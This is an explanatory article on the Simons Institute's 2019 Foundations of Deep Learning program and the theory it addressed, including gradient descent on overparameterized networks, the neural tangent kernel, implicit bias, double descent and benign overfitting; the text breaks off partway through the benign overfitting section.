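# The Simons Institute's Foundations of Deep Learning Program, Summer 2019

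## What was the program, and where did it fit in the institute's work on deep learning?

Foundations of Deep Learning was a research program that the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing ran in the summer of 2019. The participants were theorists and practitioners who wanted to explain why deep neural networks work as well as they do. The program opened with four days of lectures at the end of May and continued with a research workshop in July.

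In 2012, the Simons Foundation, a private funder in New York, gave $60 million to establish the institute at the University of California, Berkeley. The two are separate organizations. The institute mainly runs programs that each focus on a single subject and usually last a semester. Some researchers stay for the whole program, while others visit for the workshops.

### Training error, test error and interpolation

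Deep learning means fitting a neural network to data. A network is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write the standard case as

$$f(x;\theta)=\sigma_L(W_L\,\sigma_{L-1}(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma_1(W_1x)\cdots)).$$

Here $x$ is the input (the pixels of an image, say), each $W$ is a table of parameters, $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, and each $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training looks for a $\theta$ that makes the average error on $n$ known examples small:

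$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i;\theta),y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer for example $i$ and $\ell$ measures how bad a wrong answer is. This average is the training error. What people actually care about is the expected error on new examples from the same source, $L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(x;\theta),y)$. They estimate it by trying the model on examples that they kept out of training, which gives the test error. Generalization is the name for how well a trained model does on such new data.

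A toy example shows how the two errors can differ. Suppose someone wants to predict how long a courier's trip takes, using the rule minutes = *a* × miles + *b* × parcels, where *a* and *b* are the parameters. In truth, each mile takes two minutes and parcels make no difference. The only trip on record covered 2 miles with 1 parcel and took 5 minutes instead of 4 because of a red light, and that extra minute is noise.

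Gradient descent is the usual way to choose the parameters. It starts from some initial values, computes which small change would reduce the training error fastest, makes that change and repeats. (The stochastic version, SGD, uses only a few examples at each step, which keeps it practical on large data sets.) Suppose *a* and *b* start at 0 and the error is the square of the difference between the predicted and recorded times. The rule first predicts 0 minutes, while the recorded time is 5. Because *a* multiplies two miles and *b* only one parcel, each step raises *a* twice as much as *b*. With a step size of 0.05, the first step gives *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and a prediction of 2.5 minutes. The second gives *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.75 and a prediction of 3.75 minutes. Each step halves the remaining gap, so the parameters approach *a* = 2, *b* = 1, which predict exactly 5 minutes and give zero training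 error.

This model has two parameters and one training example, so it is overparameterized, meaning that it has more parameters than training examples. It also interpolates, which means it fits every training example exactly, red light included. Every other pair with 2*a* + *b* = 5 fits exactly too, including *a* = 0, *b* = 5 and *a* = 2.5, *b* = 0. If the courier next travels 1 mile with 1 parcel, the trip should take 2 minutes. The solution that gradient descent found predicts 3 minutes, and the other two predict 5 and 2.5, so their squared test errors are 1, 9 and 0.25. The true rule predicts the new trip exactly, but its training error is 1. Because all three solutions fit the training data equally well, the test error depends heavily on which one the training method finds. Theorists call a method's tendency to find certain solutions over others its implicit bias.

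### Why theorists were puzzled

Statisticians had long advised against using models like this. If a class of models is simple relative to the amount of data, theorists can prove that training error is close to true error for every model in the class at once, a guarantee called uniform convergence. A model that does well in training will then also do well on new data. The guarantee no longer holds when the class is rich enough to fit anything, including noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) quote a textbook's statement that interpolating fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all."

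Deep networks did not behave that way. Bartlett, Long and their co-authors point to an experiment in which researchers trained standard networks with SGD to fit a well-known image data set perfectly. The networks still predicted respectably on new images, even when the researchers had mislabeled a significant share of the training examples.

Training was also a puzzle. In the courier example, the training error is a smooth bowl with no bad places to get stuck. For a deep network, it is a non-convex function of the parameters, shaped more like a mountain range, and there is no obvious reason a method that only steps downhill should reach the bottom. In practice it gets very close, and it does so more easily when the network has parameters to spare. Bartlett and colleagues remark in the 2021 survey that seeking tractability in extra parameters would have looked "completely foolish" from the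 standpoint of classical learning theory, since uniform convergence does not cover the resulting models.

*Foundations of Deep Learning*, a set of overview slides from August 2019, condenses all this into three questions. When can training reach zero error on noisy data? In which of those cases does error on new data go down? And what is gained relative to the amount of computation?

### The 2017 program

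The second of those questions had come up at the institute before. According to Bartlett and colleagues, accurate prediction by interpolating models "emerged as an intriguing mystery" at its Foundations of Machine Learning program in spring 2017, and several groups studied it over the next two years. The 2019 program may therefore not have been the institute's first large engagement with deep learning.

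The Simons Institute's broad 2017 program brought over fifty scientists to Berkeley, according to the announcement of its public panel *Machine Learning Today and Tomorrow*. The program began in January with a five-day boot camp, about a fifth of which was on deep learning (timetable on the machine learning blog Nuit Blanche, 2017). Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon taught a four-lecture tutorial on deep learning that took up all of Thursday, and Sergey Levine of Berkeley gave one lecture on deep learning for robots. The other lectures covered optimization, submodular functions, reinforcement learning, interactive learning, Bayesian methods, tensor decompositions and natural language.

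Deep learning had a larger place in the workshop on representation learning, which filled the last week of March. The abstract, reprinted in Nuit Blanche's *Saturday Morning Videos* (2017), describes a deep network as a top layer that classifies and lower layers that simultaneously learn a representation of the input that makes classifying easy. The workshop's goals included developing a theory of this process, which the abstract describes as interesting partly because it involves non-convex optimization, and exploring what generalization theory would look like for representations. Both theorists and practitioners were to take part. Without its date, the abstract could be mistaken for one from 2019. By contrast, the program's May workshop, which Nuit Blanche (2017) also covered, aimed at Bayesian estimation, sampling and reinforcement learning, and its list of target areas does not mention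 deep networks.

The institute had held a day of teaching and a week-long workshop on deep learning in spring 2017, and one of the 2019 program's central questions came out of that spring. Calling the program the institute's "first large engagement" with deep learning is therefore an overstatement. But in 2019 deep learning had a program to itself, possibly for the first time.

At least one researcher took part in both programs. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite was a long-term participant in 2017, while finishing a doctorate at Cambridge. *Gintare Karolina Dziugaite*, a profile from Mila, the Quebec AI institute where she is an associate member, traces her work on generalization in deep learning to that stay and notes her return as a fellow in summer 2019. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Gintare Karolina Dziugaite* also lists a 2019 research fellowship at the Simons Institute.

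### The boot camp of May 2019

The 2019 boot camp ran from 28 to 31 May and was meant to introduce participants to the program's main themes. Carron (2019), who writes Nuit Blanche, listed thirteen lectures and a session on open problems.

| Subject | Lecturers | Lectures | What the subject is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Peter Bartlett (UC Berkeley) and Sasha Rakhlin (MIT) | 4 | When a small training error means a small error on new data |
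| Overparameterized networks | Jason Lee (University of Southern California) | 2 | Why training succeeds on networks with more parameters than data |
| Implicit regularization | Nati Srebro (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago) | 2 | Which of many perfect fits a training method picks |
| Nearest neighbors | Kamalika Chaudhuri (UC San Diego) | 2 | Predicting from the most similar training examples |
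| Approximation power | Matus Telgarsky (University of Illinois) | 1 | Which functions a network can represent |
| Adversarial examples | Sébastien Bubeck (Microsoft Research) | 1 | Inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong |
| Generative models | Elchanan Mossel (MIT) | 1 | Models that produce new data |

Six of the thirteen lectures were about generalization or bore on it, a clear emphasis, although lecture counts are a crude measure of what people think is important. Four were on generalization itself. Going by the references in *Foundations of Deep Learning*, Rakhlin gave the first and third of these, and Bartlett the second and fourth. Srebro's two lectures were on implicit bias (also called implicit regularization), which was a leading candidate explanation for why overparameterized models generalize. Lee's two lectures covered optimization.

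The deep learning boot camp covered nearest neighbors, an old method that involves no network. Its simplest version copies the label of the closest training example. This version automatically interpolates, or fits the training data perfectly, because the closest example to a training point is that point itself. Researchers can therefore use it to study perfect fits without the complications of a network. That may be why the organizers chose it, but this is a guess.

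Approximation had a single lecture, although it is probably where depth matters most. Two years later, Bartlett and colleagues acknowledged in a survey that none of the results they reviewed showed any benefit of depth for optimization or generalization, though they thought depth was likely to be crucial for expressing natural functions compactly. The theory was about large models, and depth played little part in it.

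No lecture title mentions images, language or reinforcement learning, or suggests a practical lesson in building or training a network. The August slides cite the May lectures by Bartlett, Rakhlin and Lee for the theory, but Salakhutdinov's 2017 tutorial for the practical routine (choose a model, initialize it, train it until it interpolates, then regularize it). No lecture title addresses the slides' third question, about what one gets for the extra computation.

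### The July workshop and the talks of August

The workshop Frontiers of Deep Learning followed in mid-July. At least twenty of its talks went online between 16 and 18 July, and they cover a much wider range of topics than the boot camp did.

Some talks continued directly from May. One was titled "On the Foundations of Deep Learning: SGD, Overparametrization, and Generalization", and others covered computation in very wide networks, the difference between "kernel" and "deep" regimes of training (roughly, whether a network's features stay fixed or change during training), and how different low-error solutions connect to each other. Aarti Singh of Carnegie Mellon gave a talk called *Sample-complexity of Estimating Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), on how many examples it takes to estimate these two common kinds of network.

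Robustness took up a much larger share of the July talks than of the boot camp, where one lecture out of thirteen was on adversarial examples. Four of the twenty July talks covered adversarial changes to inputs and defenses against them, and a fifth covered what happens when the data shift between training and use. Two more were about interpretation, the attempt to work out what a trained network is doing. Bin Yu of Berkeley gave one of them, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)* (2019). Benjamin Recht's talk was titled "Training on the Test Set and Other Heresies".

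Speakers also covered applications, with talks on medical imaging and on perception in autonomous systems from the point of view of control theory. Other talks were about the design of learning methods, including one on learning the optimizer and one by Qiang Liu on growing a network's architecture step by step during training.

Yasaman Bahri, a visitor in the program and an invited speaker at the workshop, came to deep learning from physics. She earned a doctorate in condensed matter physics at Berkeley in 2017, joined Google's Brain team as a resident that year, and became a research scientist there in 2019. Physicists have a lot of practice with systems of many interacting parts whose behavior becomes simpler as the number of parts grows, and very wide neural networks are one such system.

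Another ten talks, which appear to be from a further event of the same program, went online on 5 and 6 August. Their subjects are even further from the program's main topic. Chelsea Finn of Stanford spoke about learning new tasks from a handful of examples, in a lecture that the course directory Class Central lists as *Flexible Neural Networks and the Frontiers of Meta-Learning*. Jennifer Listgarten of Berkeley spoke about designing molecules, in a lecture listed there as *Machine Learning-Based Design of Proteins and Small Molecules*. *Knowledge Is Embedded in Language Neural Networks but Can They Reason?* was about whether language networks can reason and, judging from Class Central's outline, went as far as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, and the transformer design it was built on. Another talk was about aligning machine learning objectives with human values. The four talks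 of 6 August were all about the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

Between May and August, the subject matter widened from a fairly tight set of mathematical questions to nearly the whole field. Some widening was bound to happen, because a boot camp teaches common background and a workshop collects whatever its speakers are working on. Participants were still interested in the mathematics, and one August talk, on whether "deeper" is better only when "shallow" is good, was as theoretical as anything in the boot camp.

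### What came after

From 15 to 18 October 2019, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a meeting called "Theory of Deep Learning: Where next?", with Jason Lee and Bin Yu among its organizers. Its agenda, published as *Workshop on Theory of Deep Learning* (2019), overlaps heavily with the Berkeley one. Yu spoke again on interpreting deep networks. Rong Ge's talk, on the connections between low-loss solutions, had the same title as a July talk in Berkeley. Srebro's title, "Kernel and Rich Regimes in Deep Learning", differs by a few words from one on the July list. Dziugaite, still affiliated with the Simons Institute, spoke on PAC-Bayesian methods, which bound the error of a randomized model by how far training has moved it from a starting guess.

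This overlap is a reason to be careful about crediting the Berkeley program with particular results. The same few dozen people presented the same work in several places within months of each other, so a talk in Berkeley in July is weak evidence that anyone did the work there.

The institute held a Deep Learning Reunion in August 2020, where Bahri was again an invited speaker. Around October of that year, it hosted an event on deep reinforcement learning, where Sham Kakade, who had helped organize the 2017 boot camp, gave a talk titled *Policy Gradients Methods, Neural Policy Classes, and Distribution Shift*. Two of the August 2019 talks also had policy gradients or policy optimization in their titles.

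Meanwhile, the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation had begun jointly funding longer research collaborations on the mathematical and scientific foundations of deep learning. Their members met at the Simons Foundation's building in New York on 30 September and 1 October 2021 to report on the first year. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* (2021) lists the aims as developing mathematical and statistical tools to understand where deep learning succeeds and fails, guiding the design of better methods, and starting work on the new mathematical problems that arise.

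The summer 2019 program may have helped these collaborations to form, but they might equally have formed without it. Bartlett organized the New York meeting with René Vidal of Johns Hopkins, and both Bartlett and Srebro spoke at it. Together with Rakhlin, they had taught six of the program's thirteen boot camp lectures. But the foundation's announcement does not mention the Berkeley program, and in a field this small, shared names are weak evidence of a connection. Srebro, for example, had also been on the Princeton agenda.

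The institute later held more events on deep learning. Its Deep Learning Theory Workshop and Summer School included a lecture by Aditi Raghunathan, *Understanding the Robustness of Deep Learning*, which was partly about adapting a pre-trained model to a new task, a practice that does not appear in any of the 2019 boot camp titles. In the academic year 2024–25 the institute ran a special year on large language models and transformers, a technology that had taken up part of one talk in August 2019.

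## Why can gradient descent train networks with far more parameters than data?

The training error of a deep network is non-convex, so gradient descent could get stuck in local minima, points where the error is lower than anywhere nearby but not the lowest possible. *Survey of Overparametrization and Optimization* (Lee, 2019) cites a proof that the training error of even a single artificial neuron can have exponentially many local minima. Lee asked whether the practical success of gradient descent was just "alchemy".

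A September 2019 copy of the slides from Lee's boot camp lectures, which may differ slightly from what he showed in May, includes a 2014 experiment in which SGD trained larger networks more easily than smaller ones. Practitioners had a matching rule of thumb that if the training error would not go down, they should make the network bigger until it did. Theorists wanted to know how much bigger the network had to be and why the extra size helps. The 16 August talk, *Foundations of Deep Learning overview*, divides the known answers into "static" results, about the shape of the whole error surface, and "dynamic" results, about the path that training takes across it.

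### The shape of the error surface

A point with zero slope can also be a saddle, which curves up in some directions and down in others, like a mountain pass. Saddles rarely stop gradient descent. Suppose the surface has curvature −1 along one direction and the step size is 0.1. Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle along that direction by 1.1, so an offset of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 73 steps. Gradient descent gets stuck only if the initial offset is exactly zero, which almost never happens with a random start.

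If every local minimum is a global one, and every saddle curves downward somewhere, gradient descent will reach a global minimum. Du and Lee had proved that both conditions hold for two-layer networks whose neurons square their input, if the width (the number of neurons in the hidden layer) is at least roughly the smaller of $d$ and $\sqrt n$. Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the number of training examples. Results were much weaker for the more common ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Those results needed "tons of assumptions", and Lee describes the proof for a network of two neurons as "extraordinarily painful trigonometry".

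For deeper networks, several groups proved results that require one layer with at least about $n$ neurons. Such a layer turns each example into a list of at least $n$ numbers, and the $n$ lists are almost always linearly independent. The weights above the layer can then fit all $n$ targets exactly, so from any point there is a path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. But gradient descent may not find that path. Deep networks can have saddles that are flat to higher order, and escaping some of these is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient general method. Lee concluded that these theorems have no implications for whether SGD reaches a global minimum.

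### The path of training

The alternative was to follow gradient descent from its random start and show that a perfect fit lies close by. If the width is polynomial in $n$ and the random start has a particular scale, gradient descent finds an approximate global minimum in polynomial time. Course slides from the University of Washington credit this theorem to Du, Allen-Zhu, Zou and their co-authors in 2018 and 2019. The polynomials were large. The table gives the widths from Lee's lectures and the August talk, ignoring constants, and illustrates them with a data set of 60,000 examples.

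| What the theorem guarantees | Network | Width | Width for 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local minima are global, and gradient descent can escape the saddles | Two layers, squaring neurons | $\min(\sqrt n, d)$ | 245 or fewer |
| A route that never goes uphill leads to a global minimum | Deep, with one very wide layer | $n$ | 60,000 |
| Gradient descent itself reaches a global minimum | Deep, random start | $n^2$ or more, often growing with depth | 3.6 billion or more |

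The guarantee people wanted required by far the widest networks. Lee noted that assumptions about the data could greatly reduce the required width, and that in residual networks, where connections skip over layers, the width need not grow with depth.

### The neural tangent kernel argument

Most of the training-path proofs rest on one idea, which is to replace the network by a linear approximation. Write $\theta_0$ for the starting parameters. While $\theta$ stays close to $\theta_0$,

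$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side can be a complicated function of the input $x$, but it is linear in the parameters, like the courier rule minutes = *a* × miles + *b* × parcels. The parameters multiply features, which were miles and parcels in the courier rule and are now the entries of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$. Each entry measures how much the prediction for $x$ changes when one parameter changes slightly.

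Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are these gradients for the $n$ training examples, and let $r$ be the list of prediction errors, $r_i=f(x_i;\theta)-y_i$. Take $\frac12\|r\|^2$ as the training error (averaging over examples would only change the speed), and make the steps infinitely small so that time runs continuously. Gradient descent then moves the parameters at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\Phi^\top r.$$

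In the linear approximation, a small parameter change alters the errors by $\Phi$ times that change. Therefore

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\Phi\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\Phi\Phi^\top r=-Kr,\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta_0).$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), evaluated on the training examples. The entry $K_{ij}$ is large when the same parameters strongly affect the predictions for examples $i$ and $j$, so correcting one prediction also changes the other.

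Because $K$ is symmetric, the error list splits into perpendicular parts, one for each eigenvector of $K$. The part with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks independently of the others, as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The smallest eigenvalue belongs to the slowest part, which gives

$$\|r(t)\|^2\le e^{-2\lambda_{\min}t}\,\|r(0)\|^2.$$

If $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, the training error goes to zero exponentially fast for any labels, but if it is zero, some pattern of errors never shrinks. In the courier example, $K$ is the single number $2^2+1^2=5$. With squared error and a step size of 0.05, each step removes 2 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.5 of the gap, which is the halving seen earlier. If two recorded trips had the same mileage and parcel count but different times, $K$ would have a zero eigenvalue, and no choice of *a* and *b* would fit both. Overparameterization matters because all $n$ eigenvalues can be positive only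 if there are at least $n$ parameters.

The remaining step is to show that the real network stays close to its linear approximation, and this is where width comes in. Take the two-layer network

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

with $m$ neurons. Lee's heuristic argument compares two quantities. The total distance that the parameters must travel to fit the data hardly depends on $m$, since many neurons can each contribute a little. But the curvature of $f$ as a function of its parameters falls like $1/\sqrt m$. A network 100 times as wide therefore departs from its linear approximation by about a tenth as much. With enough width, the kernel barely changes during training, its smallest eigenvalue stays positive, and the bound above survives with a somewhat slower rate.

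The broader hypothesis is that overparameterization puts a perfect fit close to almost any starting point. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) call this "essentially conjectural at the moment" in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*. Extra parameters alone do not guarantee such a fit, because a model whose output depends on only a few of its parameters may be unable to fit the data however many others it has.

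### What the kernel regime leaves out

The proof works because the network's features barely change during training, which is also the main objection to it. A network in this kernel regime predicts with the features it got from its random initialization. If deep learning is useful because networks learn good features from data, then the theory explains how training succeeds in a case where that feature learning is missing.

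Lee listed evidence for this objection. To learn a single ReLU neuron with $d$ inputs, a method that combines fixed random features needs a number of features exponential in $d$, or exponentially large weights, while a network that can adjust its neurons learns the function from a number of examples proportional to $d$. For one simple distribution built from four ReLU neurons, kernel methods do no better than guessing with fewer than about $d^2$ examples. In experiments, networks trained with SGD had also been more accurate than the corresponding NTK predictors.

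He suspected that practical networks leave the kernel regime mainly because of their step size. As a network gets wider, staying in that regime requires smaller steps than practitioners take. He introduced this part of the lecture as opinions "only lightly grounded in mathematics", but it has held up well.

### Implicit bias and the minimum-norm solution

Reaching zero training error leaves open which of the many perfect fits training will find. In linear regression there is an exact answer. Let $X$ be the matrix of inputs, one row per example, and let $\beta$ be the coefficients. Each step of gradient descent has the form

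$$\beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta X^\top(X\beta-y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, so it adds some combination of the rows of $X$. Starting from zero, $\beta$ is always such a combination. Any other perfect fit equals $\beta+u$ with $Xu=0$, which makes $u$ perpendicular to every row and hence to $\beta$. By Pythagoras, $\|\beta+u\|^2=\|\beta\|^2+\|u\|^2$, and so gradient descent has found the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Nobody asked for a small norm; it comes from the method. (Whether such solutions predict well is the subject of the next section.) In the kernel regime the same argument applies to the change in the network's parameters, and training finds the perfect fit of the linearized model that is nearest to the start.

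Other biases are possible. A single training example might require $b_1+2b_2=2$. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.4, 0.8), which is proportional to the inputs 1 and 2. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1), which ignores the first input. If only a few inputs actually matter, a preference for sparse solutions like the second is a great advantage.

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Golan and colleagues, 2019) showed that gradient descent can train a network in either the kernel or the rich regime, depending on the scale of the starting parameters. It built on Chizat and Bach's observation that a large scale leads to the kernel regime. The paper, whose authors include Lee and Srebro, dates from June 2019, between the boot camp and the July workshop. In the longer version, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) say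 they did part of the work while visiting the Simons Institute. They do not name the program, but their statement is better evidence of a connection to it than a talk title.

Their main model is linear regression written in an unusual way. Each coefficient is a difference of squares, $\beta_i=w_{+,i}^2-w_{-,i}^2$, and every $w$ starts at the same value $\alpha$, so all coefficients start at zero whatever $\alpha$ is. The choice of $\alpha$ still affects training because a change in $w$ has a larger effect on $w^2$ when $w$ is already large. With a large $\alpha$, the $w$'s change little relative to their size, and the model trains like ordinary linear regression. With a small $\alpha$, growth compounds, and the coefficient with the strongest signal accounts for most of the fit before the others have grown much.

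For very small steps they derived the exact result,

$$\beta_i=2\alpha^2\sinh(s_i),\qquad \sinh(s)=\tfrac12(e^s-e^{-s}),$$

where $s_i$ is the error signal for input $i$, added up over training. In the example, $s_2=2s_1$, because the second input is twice the first. Solving for the perfect fit gives the following:

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.400 | 0.800 |
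| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 |

In general, gradient descent picks the perfect fit that minimizes

$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_i q(\beta_i/\alpha^2),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}(z/2).$$

For small $z$, $q$ behaves like $z^2/4$, which gives the Euclidean norm. For large $z$, it grows like $|z|\log|z|$, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero the minimizer approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Woodworth et al. call this limit rich, and no kernel can reproduce its bias.

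With 1,000 inputs of which 5 matter, the rich limit requires on the order of 5 × log 1,000, or about 35 examples (ignoring constants), while the kernel regime requires on the order of 1,000. But starting closer to zero slows training, because the point where all parameters are zero is a saddle, and leaving its neighborhood takes longer from a closer start. In this two-layer model, $\alpha$ may have to be exponentially small to get near the rich limit. With three or more layers, a polynomially small $\alpha$ is enough, so depth helps, at least in a toy model.

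### Experiments on non-linear networks

The formula covers only simple models, so Woodworth and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU networks, multiplying their standard random initial weights by $\alpha$. In a small synthetic problem, networks with large initial weights stayed in the kernel regime, and leaving that regime could reduce the test error.

The clearest numbers come from MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Two-layer networks with 5,000 hidden neurons all classified every training image correctly, but their test error was about 1.4% for $\alpha$ up to 2 and about 2.4% for $\alpha$ of 50 or more, a difference of about 100 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Training only the output layer, on top of fixed random features, gave a test error of 2.7%, so the networks with large $\alpha$ had gained little from training their hidden layer. A larger convolutional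 network behaved similarly on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs.

In all these experiments the standard start, $\alpha=1$, was just outside the kernel regime. The paper suggests this is because practitioners have worked hard to find starts that both train easily and generalize. The explanation is plausible, but a few small experiments cannot establish it. The MNIST network also shows how loose the 2019 guarantees were. It fit 60,000 images with 5,000 neurons, while the general theorems required billions.

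### How the account has changed

By 2026 many theorists had stopped treating the kernel regime as the main model of a wide network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the NTK limit is probably "not the right one to study", because a network's internal features do not change in it. Even an infinitely wide network learns features if the final layer's weights shrink like 1/width instead of 1/√width, because the other weights then have to move further to compensate.

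This idea already existed in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer, and Lee's lectures listed it as a separate line of work. Around 2020 and 2021, researchers extended it to networks of any depth. The resulting rules for scaling the starting weights and step sizes, known as the Maximal Update Parameterization, let engineers tune the step size on a small model and keep nearly the same setting for a much wider one. The kernel regime is also still useful. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence, including work from 2025, that fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular task) is close to linear.

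The NTK derivation also assumed infinitely small steps, under which the training error falls smoothly, but real steps are finite. In a valley with curvature $\lambda$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the valley floor by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the process is stable only if $\lambda<2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands on the opposite side of the valley, 1.5 times as far from the floor.

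In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and co-authors found that when networks are trained on the full data set at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about that limit, $2/\eta$, and then hovers there. They named this state the edge of stability. The training error went up and down over short stretches but kept falling in the long run. Later work explained that training does not diverge because the oscillations push the parameters toward flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down.

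In 2025 Cohen and others averaged out the oscillations. The smoothed path closely follows gradient descent with infinitely small steps plus a penalty on curvature, and the step size helps determine how strong the penalty is. Step size is therefore a source of implicit bias, as the starting scale is, which fits Lee's hunch from 2019 that the "learning rate is key". The 2025 result covers several training methods, but only when every step uses all the data, and it does not explain the initial rise in curvature. Theorists have proved that this rise happens in deep linear networks, but they do not yet have a quantitative explanation for realistic non-linear ones.

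## When does a model that fits noisy data exactly still predict well?

If the labels are noisy, the smallest-norm solution that gradient descent finds in linear regression fits the noise too. Deep networks also fit noise, but they often still predict well.

### Networks that fit random labels

Much of this work builds on an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in the photograph set CIFAR10 with a random choice among its ten classes, so the images no longer carried any information about the labels. With the networks and step sizes unchanged, SGD still fit the random labels and took only a little longer. The networks in the table, trained without explicit regularization, all reached at least 99.8% accuracy on their training data.

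| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, a network fit 95.2% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fit all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the remaining signal while memorizing the random labels.

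This was bad news for the usual guarantees. A standard measure of how rich a class of models is, the Rademacher complexity, is the average of

$$\sup_h \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i h(x_i)$$

over random labels $s_i=\pm1$. It measures how well the best model $h$ in the class can match pure noise. For a class that can match nearly any labeling, it is close to 1, and the resulting guarantee is only that the error is at most about 100%.

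Explicit regularization did not solve the puzzle either. Adding random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of the accuracy was there without them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks do not have a simple model class even in an "effective sense". On real labels, SGD might still produce only a small, well-behaved subset of the models it can reach, and a guarantee for that subset might be enough.

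### Double descent

According to textbooks, test error follows a U as models grow, falling while they are too simple and rising once they start fitting noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the point where models fit the training data exactly. They trained models with $N$ random features on 10,000 handwritten digits, choosing the smallest-norm solution when several fit perfectly. Test error followed the U and peaked at $N=10{,}000$, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features it fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U, and this second fall gives double descent its name.

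Networks with one hidden layer behaved similarly. With several classes, test error peaks when the number of parameters is roughly the number of examples times the number of classes. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, this is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons. For ImageNet it would be about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had at the time, and Belkin and colleagues thought the older U-shaped curve was a better guide for those networks.

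Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in $p$ directions, and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$. On average, fitting the noise adds the following to the test error:

$$\sigma^2\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ if } p<n-1,\qquad \sigma^2\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ if } p>n+1.$$

With $n=100$ examples this gives:

| Directions $p$ | Added test error, in units of $\sigma^2$ |
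|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near $p=n$, the model has little or no choice of perfect fit. It has to use every direction, including some along which the training inputs barely vary, so it needs huge coefficients to fit even a little noise. With more directions there are many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest norm has much smaller coefficients. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues found that going from 40 to 4,000 random features reduced the scaled norm from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became smoother.

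However, the table leaves out the signal. The smallest-norm fit only uses directions that the training examples span, so when all directions have equal variance, it misses a share $1-n/p$ of the signal's variance. At $p=1{,}000$ that is 90%, and the model is nearly useless even though the noise does little harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes double descent largely to variance near the threshold and cautions that larger models do not always generalize better. A perfect fit predicts well only when the signal lies in directions that are easy to learn from the data and the fit absorbs the noise in other directions.

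### The benign overfitting theorem

In June 2019, Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens in linear regression. The label is $y=x^\top\theta^*+\text{noise}$, where $\theta^*$ is the best possible parameter vector, and there are enough parameters for a perfect fit. The minimum-norm estimator is

$$\hat\theta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y,$$

where $X$ has one training input per row and $y$ now lists all the training labels. The theorem bounds the excess error $\mathcal E=L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta^*)$, the amount by which the fit does worse than the best linear rule on new data.

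The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let $\Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ be their covariance, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\cdots$. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along one direction. Set aside the $k$ largest, and let $T_k=\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots$ be the sum of the rest. Two "effective ranks" describe what is left:

$$r_k=\frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}.$$

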